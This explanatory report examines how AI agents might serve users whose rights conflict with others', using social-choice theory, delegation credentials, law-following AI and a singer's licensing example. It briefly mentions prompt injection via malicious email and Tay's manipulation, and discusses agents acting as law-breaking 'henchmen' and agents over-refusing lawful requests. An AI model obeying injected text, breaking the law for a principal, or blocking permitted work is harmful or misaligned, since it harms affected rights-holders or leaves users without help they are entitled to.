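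A smaller β still reduces strategic voting. In Fickinger and colleagues' example of three people voting on three options, a third of all possible preferences gave a voter reason to vote strategically when her vote had no direct consequences for her. The share fell to a ninth when β was 1. They also cite Tay, a 2016 Microsoft chatbot that pranksters taught to make racist comments within a day. The pranksters lost nothing by abusing Tay on Twitter, but Fickinger and colleagues think they would have behaved if it had learned from their work accounts.

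Even honest behaviour mostly reveals people's favourites. If one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6, the middle option has the highest total, but neither person would choose it. Fickinger and colleagues therefore have the machine let people take turns choosing and reward each person for a given option only once, so that they reveal their lower-ranked choices too. In the worst case, the ratio of the best possible total to the method's expected total grows roughly with the square root of the number of options.

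The collegial condition is plausible for an assistant that has watched the duo run their own business for years. It is much less plausible for a single large licence, because the singer could turn down several small adverts to influence a deal worth far more than all of them. In the model, this means β is too low.

### When the principals disagree about the facts

People who share an assistant may also expect different things to happen. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi covers the case where they hold the same beliefs. In that case, the assistant can find a Pareto optimal plan, in which nobody can do better without someone else doing worse, by giving each person's reward a fixed weight and maximizing the weighted total.

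Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, show that fixed weights fail when the principals' beliefs differ. (Nishant Desai is not the Desai who wrote with Riedl about agency law.) In their example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. A whole cake is worth 30 to either of them, half is worth 20, and none is worth 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. Splitting the cake gives each of them 20. But if the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this plan even though one of them will get nothing.

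To carry out such a plan, the robot multiplies each person's weight by the probability that person had assigned to what the robot sees. If both weights start at 0.5 and the cake looks red, Alice's becomes 0.45 and Bob's 0.05. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 0.45 × 30 = 13.5, and splitting it scores 10. In effect, the robot settles a bet between them. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) had already proved that every policy with fixed weights leaves Alice or Bob worse off in expectation than the bet does.

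Desai and colleagues also simulated a robot crossing a frozen lake for two principals who wanted it to reach different goals. One believed that every move would succeed, and the other believed that a fifth of them would fail. In one run, the robot first headed for the second principal's goal, then turned towards the first's after eight successful moves in a row. In another, on slippery ice, its first move failed. The first principal had thought this impossible, so her weight fell permanently to zero. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that a principal who sees this happening may be tempted to stop cooperating.

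This might be a sensible arrangement for a shared advertising budget. If the singer expects video adverts to sell more copies of her album and her record company expects radio to do better, they could agree in advance that the budget should follow whoever predicts sales more accurately. It would be a strange way to treat an exclusive licence, which does not shrink when its holder misjudges the market.

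### Why a right is not a weight

Chen and colleagues observe that companies commonly train assistants on people's preferences by reducing the feedback to a single score. This score does not represent several people with separate objectives and authority. For example, a singer who has assigned some of her rights may care intensely about those rights but have no say over them.

Suppose a car maker wants her voice in an advert. It could use a digital replica of her voice (x) or a rough early demo recording (y), or there could be no advert (z). She has kept the right to refuse the replica, but the record company owns the demo and may license it without asking her. She would prefer no advert, but she would choose the replica over the demo because it would sound better. The company would prefer the replica because the car maker would pay more for it. The table gives invented money values to these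 preferences, measured against having no advert.

| Option | Value to the singer | Value to the record company |
|---|---|---|
| x: the replica | –$20,000 | +$100,000 |
| y: the old recording | –$50,000 | +$60,000 |
| z: no advert | $0 | $0 |

An assistant that adds the values chooses the replica, which is worth $80,000 in total, and overrides the singer's right to refuse it. Giving her preferences more weight does not protect both rights. If each of her dollars counts *w* times as much as one of the company's, the replica scores 100 – 20*w* (in thousands), the old recording scores 60 – 50*w*, and no advert scores zero. The assistant chooses the replica when *w* is below five and no advert when it is above five. Choosing no advert overrides the company's right to license its recording.

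No value of *w* makes the assistant choose the old recording, because both parties prefer the replica. But if they make no deal, their contract leads to the old recording, because she refuses the replica and the company then licenses the demo.

### Sen's paradox

The economist Amartya Sen showed in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) that letting each party decide certain matters can conflict with following a preference they all share. In the advert example, the singer decides between x and z, so z should beat x. The company decides between y and z, so y should beat z. Both prefer x to y, so x should beat y. Every option therefore loses to another, which leaves the assistant with none to choose.

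Sen proved that no rule that works for all possible preferences can both follow everyone's unanimous preferences and let two people each decide between one pair of options. In his example, retold in Suzumura (2007), *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures*, a prude and a less prudish man argue over who should read *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the other man enjoy it. The other man would most like the prude to read it. Their preferences have the same pattern as those of the singer and the company. According to the website Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung has since proved that the conflict can persist even when people describe the same events in different terms.

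### Waiving or selling a right

In 1974 Gibbard replied with a rule under which a person waives a right if using it could prompt others to respond in a way that leaves her no better off. Suzumura notes that Gibbard was appealing to the libertarian idea that people may trade their rights if they want to.

If the singer uses her right to block the replica, the company can use its own right to choose the old recording over no advert. She would then lose $50,000 instead of $20,000, so she waives her right. The company has no similar reason to waive its right, because no advert is already its worst result, and that right rules out no advert. Everyone prefers the replica to the old recording, which rules out the old recording, so the rule selects the replica.

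The singer still loses $20,000 under this solution, while the company gets its favourite result. If the company pays her $30,000 for the replica licence, she instead gains $10,000 overall and the company keeps $70,000. She now prefers the replica to no advert, and the company still prefers it to the old demo recording. Both rank the replica first, so the cycle disappears. Any payment between $20,000 and $40,000 would have this effect. Below that range she would still prefer no advert, and above it the company would do better with the demo.

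She could instead try to pay the company not to use the demo. But that is worth at most $50,000 to her, and the company would want at least $60,000.

The payment also makes the deal more stable. If the company promised only not to license the demo, the singer would be tempted to back out of the replica licence once the promise was binding. Paying her when she delivers the replica removes that temptation.

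### Objections to trading rights

Suzumura objects that Gibbard's rule can give people what they dislike in their own private affairs. In Gibbard's example, two people choose the colour of their bedroom walls. One wants white and the other yellow, but each cares more about the other's walls than about his own. Both would therefore rather live with the colour they dislike if the other had to do the same, and Gibbard's rule gives them that result. Suzumura would instead limit the unanimity requirement by letting at least one person withhold from the group decision any preference that conflicts with other people's rights. Each person would then get the walls he wants.

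In the advert case, Suzumura's solution selects the old recording, which both parties like less than the replica. His objection is strong for bedroom walls, where each man is meddling in something that hardly affects him. It is weaker for the advert because, although the company owns the demo, the singer's voice is on it and it can damage her reputation.

Gibbard's rule also needs a lot of information, because someone has to trace how each party would respond to the others. Small changes meant to improve it can make it fail. The economist Jerry Kelly thought people should waive a right only if using it could leave them strictly worse off, since they lose nothing by ending up equally well off. Suzumura proves that no rule with this apparently reasonable change can work for all preferences. In his proof, one person wants to make the same choice as the other, who wants to choose differently.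 Each then has a reason to use his rights against the other's last move, and the rule rejects every option.

Bargaining also brings back the incentive to lie. The singer might claim that the replica would cost her $35,000 to get a higher fee. The company might threaten to license a demo it never intended to use. Fickinger and colleagues leave payments between the users and the machine out of their model, so their results do not show how to prevent this.

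The most serious difficulty for an AI agent is that Gibbard's rule infers a waiver from a person's preferences. An agent might correctly calculate that the singer would do better to accept the replica, but she still hasn't accepted it. OpenAI's Model Spec warns models against treating a guess about a user's decision as the decision itself, and the NO FAKES bill would require her signature on a written licence. The $30,000 offer avoids the problem because she can read it and accept or refuse it. The law may also limit what she can agree to, whatever the price, as it does for some replica clauses.

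### A right as control over one thing

Suzumura, Wulf Gaertner and Prasanta Pattanaik argue in a joint chapter that Sen's definition of a right is mistaken. It requires the group's choice to follow a person's preference between two complete outcomes. They think a right usually lets a person settle one feature of the outcome and leaves the rest to others.

They illustrate this with two men, each choosing between a white shirt and a blue one without knowing what the other will wear. One man, the conformist, likes to match, and the other likes to differ. The conformist most wants both shirts to be white, but he most fears wearing white while the other man wears blue, so he cautiously picks blue. The other man picks white. The conformist would now rather have worn white, and under Sen's definition the result may count as a violation of his right, even though he chose his own shirt freely and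 only guessed wrong about the other man's.

On this view, the singer decides whether anyone uses her replica, and the company decides whether anyone uses its recording. If she says no and the company says yes, the car maker gets the demo, and nobody has violated anyone's right. The singer and the company are still both worse off than they would be with the replica. Suzumura and his co-authors accept that rights and unanimous preferences can conflict under nearly any plausible definition, but the assistant now has an answer even when they do.

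This way of describing rights also fits the contracts better than a ranking of outcomes does, because a licence or an assignment covers particular uses. In a related recommendation, Chen and colleagues say that current assistants should preserve "person-specific boundaries" when other people become involved. The record company does not use the singer's assistant, so the assistant would need to keep a list of who controls each thing, separate from its list of people who may give it instructions.

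With such a record, the assistant could still use the methods for weighing preferences for decisions the duo share, such as how many adverts to make in a year. For the car advert, it could calculate that a replica licence at $30,000 would suit both sides and suggest that the singer offer one. If she refuses, it should not license the replica, even though that option has the highest total value.

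## Proposals for agents that check authority, worked through one example

Somebody has to write a list of who controls what before an assistant can follow it, and outsiders need a reason to believe the list. Two proposals from 2025 address parts of this problem. Under authenticated delegation, an agent could prove who sent it and what it may do. Law-following AI would refuse some illegal instructions, even from the person it works for. Neither deals directly with a user who has already given away part of what she asks her agent to handle.

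### Proving who sent the agent

A user can tell her agent to spend no more than $500, but the shop it visits never sees that limit, so the shop cannot help enforce it. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) want a website to be able to confirm that its visitor is an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that this person has permitted the action.

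The design extends OpenID Connect, the standard behind "Sign in with Google" buttons. The user logs in to an identity provider, such as Google, and registers her agent there. The agent carries three digital records called tokens. An ID token identifies the user, and an agent-ID token describes the agent. The user signs a delegation token, which links the other two and states what the agent may do and until when. It can include an address where a website can check whether she has cancelled the permission.

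She might write the permission in ordinary words, such as "answer booking enquiries, but stay out of my bank records". A language model could misread that sentence, and a malicious email could trick the model into ignoring it. South and colleagues would therefore have a model translate her words into exact rules about files, websites and tools, which she would check and conventional software would enforce. The agent could ask her about cases the rules don't cover. But people who see too many requests start approving them unread, which South and colleagues call "prompt fatigue".

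The design also reduces privacy, because the identity provider could see which services a person's agents visit. South and colleagues discuss an alternative called a verifiable credential, which is a signed statement that the agent can show directly to anyone who trusts the signer.

The European Union is building a public system that could do much of this. In *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?*, Rida (2025) explains that the EU's revised identity rules, eIDAS 2, allow a digital wallet to hold an attestation such as "X may purchase up to €100 on behalf of Y", which a merchant could verify online. But the attestation is only evidence of authority. National law still determines what the authority covers, and a €150 purchase would generally not bind the user.

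In DeMott's example, a firm sold scrap railcars to a man because he had a company email address. With credentials like these, the firm could have asked for proof that the company had authorized him, and he would have had none.

### What a valid credential leaves out

Suppose the singer in the car advert example signs a token that lets her agent accept advertising deals worth up to $50,000. The car maker's software confirms her identity, her agent's identity and the limit. Every check succeeds, even though the record company holds the advertising right. The token proves that she delegated the decision to her agent, but not that she still had the right to make it.

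Some newer systems enforce a rule much like *nemo dat*. According to the survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), cryptography can stop an agent that delegates a task from passing on more permission than it received. But the rule applies only from the user onwards. *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration* (2026) similarly proposes tracing a chain of grants back to a "trusted root". If the singer is that root, an agent can't determine from the chain which rights she still had to grant.

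Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) come closer to the problem in *Provable Authority*. They work for ChainIT, which sells the payment system they describe. An agent can produce a valid signature after the authority of the person behind it has changed, so their system checks that authority again just before each payment. In their words, an agent is "a subject of authority, not a source of it". But the system relies on an organization's own record of who may act for it, such as whether its finance director may still approve payments. Nobody keeps a comparable record of a singer's voice rights.

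The record company could issue its own credential confirming, for example, that the singer may license her voice for adverts outside Europe. That would help a car maker that already knew about the company. It would not reveal a second company with a conflicting contract, because a credential for one grant can't prove that there are no others. Only a complete register could prove that, and the United States has none for voices. An AI agent must therefore rely on the user's files and memory, and on whatever proof a claimant supplies, as in Khaby Lame's case.

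### Agents that refuse illegal orders

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) start from the point that replacing human agents with software removes a safeguard, because software doesn't risk a lawsuit or prison for obeying an unlawful order. They warn that unless AI agents are designed otherwise, they may become "AI henchmen" that break the law whenever doing so serves their principals.

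Under these proposals, developers would build agents that refuse illegal orders and do not use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. Developers would rely on the models' ability to read statutes and cases rather than program a fixed list of rules. The law would treat the agents as "legal actors" with duties but not necessarily rights, whereas the present view is that software is only its user's instrument.

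O'Keefe and colleagues give priority to central parts of criminal and constitutional law and "basic tort law", and do not insist that agents obey every law. They think the case for requiring obedience is strongest for agents that exercise government power, and are unsure what to require of private users' agents. Where the law is unclear, they suggest that an agent might predict how a court would rule, without counting on its own ability to bribe the judge or hide evidence.

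This leaves rights-holders with uncertain protection. Copyright infringement resembles a tort, but O'Keefe and colleagues do not say whether the core laws include it. Breaking a contract is usually neither a tort nor a crime, so an agent could help a singer break one without disobeying the core laws, unless its help amounted to the tort of inducing a breach.

O'Keefe and colleagues also assume, for simplicity, that each agent has one principal. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* describes an alternative in which an agent owes duties to many stakeholders and balances them. The one-principal model works better for a singer who has signed over rights, because a law-following agent could respect a record company's right without owing the company loyalty, a distinction agency law also makes.

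### Five requests from one singer

Another singer has assigned the rights in her album recordings to a label and given an advertising agency an exclusive licence to use her voice in adverts. Her AI agent can read both contracts, open her files and send email. She makes five requests of it.

The table suggests how the agent should respond. These answers apply the law of agency, assignment and licensing to facts that no court has considered, so they are not settled law.

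| Request | The right and its holder | Evidence available | Harm if the agent is wrong | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make a private birthday message in her voice | Private use of her voice, which she kept | The licence covers only adverts | Small, since few people will hear it | Act |
| Accept a paid advert | Use of her voice in adverts, held by the advertising agency | An exclusive licence with two years left | The brand may pay for rights it does not get, and she may owe damages | Decline to accept, and offer to seek consent |
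| Publish a recording's separate tracks | Copyright in the recording, held by the label | An assignment that lists the album | Copies spread and nobody can recall them | Decline unless the label agrees |
| Send her advertising contract to a lawyer | Her right to take advice, limited at most by a promise of secrecy | A confidentiality clause, perhaps with an exception for advisers | Slight if it sends the contract, but serious if it refuses | Act, after checking the address |
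| Draft a notice ending the licence | Her power to end it, if the contract gives her one | The termination clause and some emails | None from a draft, but a wrongful notice could put her in breach | Draft it with a warning, and ask before sending |

The agent should make the birthday message from a new recording on her phone, because building a voice model from her albums would copy recordings that belong to the label. It should also reconsider if a phone company is paying for the greeting and wants its slogan included, because that starts to look like an advert. Otherwise, it has no reason to ask either company, and asking would reveal a private matter to people with no say in it.

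A snack brand offers the singer $40,000 for the advert. Before declining, the agent should check which countries, media and dates the licence covers, because an advert for Japan may fall outside a European licence. If the singer says the advertising agency approved the deal by phone, the agent should ask for an email confirming it. Meanwhile, it can tell the brand that she is interested but must clear the rights first, which keeps the offer open without promising anything she may be unable to deliver.

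The separate tracks, called stems, are the vocals, drums and other parts that fans use to make remixes. She has the files on her laptop and the password to her music page, but neither gives her the right to publish the stems. If the assignment mentions only the finished album, she may be able to argue that she still owns them. Her agent should raise that with the label before publishing, since it cannot undo the release. She may well own a demo that she recorded before signing. The song's words and music have a separate copyright, so the label's consent may not be enough.

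Confidentiality clauses often let people show a contract to their professional advisers. If this one has no such exception, the agent should tell the singer but still send the contract if she wants it to. Her lawyer has to keep it secret, so the advertising agency loses very little, and she may have no other way to find out what she signed. The main risk is sending the contract to an email address that only looks like her lawyer's.

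Drafting the notice changes nobody's rights, but sending it might. The licence may not let her end it until she has given the advertising agency 30 days to correct a missed payment. Her bank records may show that the payment is late, but not that she agreed on the phone to wait. The agent should note both possibilities in the draft.

The agent's developer may be reluctant to let it help with the notice, because American states restrict who may practise law. AEI's *Will AI Agents Make the Perfect Contract* notes that courts have ruled against LegalZoom, an online legal document service, for answering specific questions about contract terms. The agent can reduce that problem by attaching the draft to the email already going to her lawyer.

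None of these responses involves reporting her to the label or the advertising agency. In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) suggest research on agents that "alert relevant parties before risky decisions". Here the relevant party is the singer. If she wants the stems released, her agent can offer to write to the label, but it should not do so without her knowledge.

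### A user who would rather pay

Suppose her contract with the advertising agency also contains a promise not to sing at events held by its clients' competitors. One of those competitors, a car maker, offers her $60,000 to perform at a private launch. She expects the advertising agency to lose about $10,000 if she performs. She has read the clause and tells her AI agent to accept because she would rather pay the damages.

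This differs from the snack advert because she never gave anyone else the right to decide where she sings. The car maker will get its concert, and the advertising agency will have a claim against her for breaking her promise. If the agency loses only $10,000 and she pays it that amount, she is still $50,000 better off and the agency is no worse off. Economists call this an efficient breach.

The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes argued in 1897 that a contractual duty is nothing more than "a prediction that you must pay damages" for breaking it. Richard Posner, a later judge, called a contract "an option to perform or pay". The philosopher Seana Shiffrin disagrees, arguing that a deliberate breach takes a decision away from the person who received the promise, and that money alone cannot put this right.

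O'Keefe and colleagues use the same essay by Holmes to criticize AI henchmen, which treat the law as Holmes's "bad man" does, by weighing the consequences of breaking it. That attitude is plainly wrong for an agent considering fraud, but it is easier to defend for contracts, because American courts usually award money for a breach instead of ordering the party to perform.

Language models disagree sharply about whether to break a contract deliberately. In *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, Rizner describes an experiment in which he and Matthew Krzus collected 158,388 decisions from five models. (Rizner works for Filevine, which sells legal software.) They asked each model whether someone should break a contract to take a more profitable offer when damages would fully compensate the other side. When not told to act as a lawyer, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, Gemini Pro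 71.3% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9% of the time. All five correctly calculated the point at which breaking the contract became profitable, so poor arithmetic does not explain the difference.

Small changes in wording also affected the results. When the contract fixed the damages in advance, the models recommended a breach 8.9 percentage points more often on average. Telling them to act as the client's attorney raised the rate of breach recommendations by 24.4 points for Claude Opus 4.1, lowered it by 21 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and left it unchanged for GPT-5. Newer models have replaced these, but the differences suggest that a user's choice of model could affect whether she keeps her promises.

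The experiment also gave the models a fact the singer's agent would not have, that damages would fully compensate the other side. Her $10,000 estimate may be a guess. The advertising agency could lose a client worth far more, and it might ask a judge to stop the concert. In *Lumley v. Wagner* (1852), an English court could not make the opera singer Johanna Wagner perform at the theatre she had signed with, but it barred her from singing for a rival. American courts have made similar orders against performers, so the singer may not be free to do the concert and pay damages.

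A year later, in *Lumley v. Gye*, the court allowed the theatre's manager to sue the rival who had lured Wagner away. The modern American version of this rule is section 766 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts. It makes a person liable if they know about a contract between two others and intentionally and improperly cause one of them to break it.

The singer cannot be liable under section 766 for breaking her own promise, and nobody can sue her software. The advertising agency might instead sue the car maker, the AI agent's developer or a business that runs the agent for her. According to a comment on section 766, a buyer does not induce a breach merely by making a deal that it knows the seller cannot perform without breaking an earlier contract. The buyer would have to do more, such as persuade the seller to abandon that contract.

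The same distinction is useful for AI agents. An agent that sends an acceptance after the singer has decided does little to cause the breach, while one that searches her contracts for promises worth breaking and urges her to break them does much more. Even then, the developer would probably know nothing about her contract. A talent agency whose staff had read it and told the software to encourage her to break it would face a greater risk of liability.

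If the law imposed duties on agents directly, as O'Keefe and colleagues propose, a court would also have to decide whether the software intended the breach. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that concepts like intent do not transfer easily to AI. Most participants at the law-following AI workshop favoured some version of a practical test that attributes to a system whatever mental state best explains its behaviour. Under that test, an agent that read the clause and then sent the acceptance might well be found to have intended the breach, even though it was only following her decision.

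On balance, the AI agent should accept the car maker's offer if the singer still wants it to after a clear warning about the possible court order and the weak basis for her $10,000 estimate. Shiffrin's objection may be a good reason for the singer to keep her promise, but it does not give the agent the right to make her keep it. The agent should not lie to the advertising agency or assure the car maker that she has no conflicting contract. A business that runs the agent for her could reasonably be more cautious, since it may be sued.

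Her willingness to pay would not similarly justify accepting the snack advert. That deal would use a right she had licensed exclusively to the advertising agency, and it could expose the snack brand to a claim as well.

### Stricter than a judge

If AI agents refused to help with any breach, the advertising agency would get the effect of a court order without going to court. In court, the agency would normally have to prove that the contract was valid and that money would not be an adequate remedy, and the singer could present her side and appeal. When an AI agent refuses, she gets no hearing, though she can still email the car maker herself.

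An agent that took contracts literally would also enforce terms that courts would not. Some replica clauses are void, and American courts generally refuse to enforce clauses that set a punitive payment for a breach. A contract may transfer a copyright permanently, but federal law lets authors end many such transfers after 35 years.

Companies also ignore many breaches they could sue over. A label may let a singer post ten seconds of an unreleased song because the attention helps sales. The report on the law-following AI workshop warns that automated compliance could make rules apply more strictly than anyone expected. It notes that people resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that agents should sometimes take legal risks and that some disobedience probably helps the law develop.

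Agents that enforced every word of a contract would mainly help companies against consumers and employees, because companies write most of the contracts between them. Hoffman, in *The Decline (and Fall) of Contracts' Empire?*, points out that written contracts now govern most ordinary consumer and employment relationships, and describes a vision of such contracts "enforced more or less automatically".

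Agents that broke promises whenever it was profitable would cause a different problem. If agents acted the way GPT-5 answered in Rizner's experiment, a small supplier could lose $300 on each of a hundred cancelled orders, and no single order would be worth suing over. People keep many promises partly because breaking them is awkward, and an agent could remove that awkwardness.

An agent can avoid both extremes by considering both whether there is a breach and what a court would do about it. This extends O'Keefe and colleagues' suggestion that agents predict court rulings. If a court would probably award only money, the agent should warn its user and let her decide. A court would probably order her to take the stems down, but fans would already have copies by then, so the agent should not publish them without the label's consent.
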